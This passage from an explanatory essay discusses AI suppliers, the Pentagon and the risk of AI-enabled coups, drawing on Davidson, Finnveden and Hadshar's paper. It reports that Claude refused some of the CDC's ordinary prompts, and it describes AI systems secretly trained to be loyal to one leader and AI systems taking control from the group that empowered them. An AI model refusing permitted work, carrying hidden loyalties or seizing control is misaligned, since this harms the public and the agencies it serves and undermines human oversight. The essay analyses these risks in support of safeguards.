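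The government also treated Anthropic differently when the company had a product that was harder to replace. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it that month, even though the Pentagon officially considered Anthropic a security risk.

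A supplier can also influence an institution through a model's training, whatever the contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Nobody showed that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, and it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Until then, a company's general safety choices limited what a public health agency could do, which is the kind of influence Park described.

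The Pentagon also had influence over its suppliers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, and over a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The March injunction prevented most of the losses. Anthropic was large enough to take the risk, but a start-up that gets most of its income from the Pentagon would probably have signed. Other suppliers now know what refusing may cost, so the Pentagon may face fewer refusals even without making threats.

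### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Amodei based his objection to autonomous warfare on reliability, but the restriction would also have kept people in a position to refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this ability to refuse matters for democracy. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and officials to run the government, and a leader planning to seize power illegally has to worry that they will refuse. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed only the leader, that obstacle would disappear, even in an established democracy. This argument is about people who deliberately take power, unlike gradual disempowerment, which requires no plot.

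They identify two other dangers. Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to him while they appeared to serve the state. A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that was better than any human at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The argument concerns systems this capable, not the chatbots that most of the Pentagon's staff now use.

The number of people involved makes a large difference. If each of n people independently has a probability p of refusing an illegal order or warning somebody, the chance that at least one does so is

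1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order or giving a warning, an order that needs 1,000 soldiers is almost certain to prompt at least one of them to do so. If 20 people supervising autonomous systems can carry it out, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the protection that numbers give, because one refusal may not stop the order and because soldiers do not act independently. They have the same training and commanders, and many will do what the person next to them does. This tendency can also help, since one respected officer who refuses may lead a whole unit to do the same.

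Critics could reply that an AI system trained to refuse unlawful orders might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that this would be hard to arrange, because a leader who regards a contract clause as a veto is unlikely to welcome a model that can refuse orders in the middle of an operation. Deciding what is lawful is also difficult. Federal judges had months to consider whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully and still disagreed, while a model might have only seconds to assess an order. It could still recognise a clearly unlawful order, such as one to arrest the members of a parliament before a vote.

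It seems doubtful that a group that seized power with AI could stop the AI systems from taking control themselves, because the group would have to give those systems enormous power and would have few people left to check on them.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise its developers more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

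The last proposal, using several suppliers, protects better against a hidden loyalty in a model than against abuse by the leader. A company that had hidden such a loyalty would control only part of the government's systems. But having several suppliers also let the Pentagon replace the one that objected, and competition between suppliers makes it easier for a leader to find one that will not object. A limit that Congress wrote into law would bind all of them, and "any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden. Enforcing the limit would still require someone who could see how the military was using the models, which Anthropic could not.

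Current uses are far from the situation Davidson and colleagues describe. GenAI.mil handles documents and research, and a soldier who uses it to write a report can still refuse an order. The military says people make the final decisions when it uses AI in combat. Neither fact guarantees much about later systems. The number of people using AI is a poor warning sign, because the military could give every soldier a chatbot without removing anyone who can refuse orders, or give one commander a few hundred autonomous weapons and barely change the number of users. A better measure would be how many people must cooperate before an order to use force takes effect, and whether any of them can report it to someone outside the chain of command.
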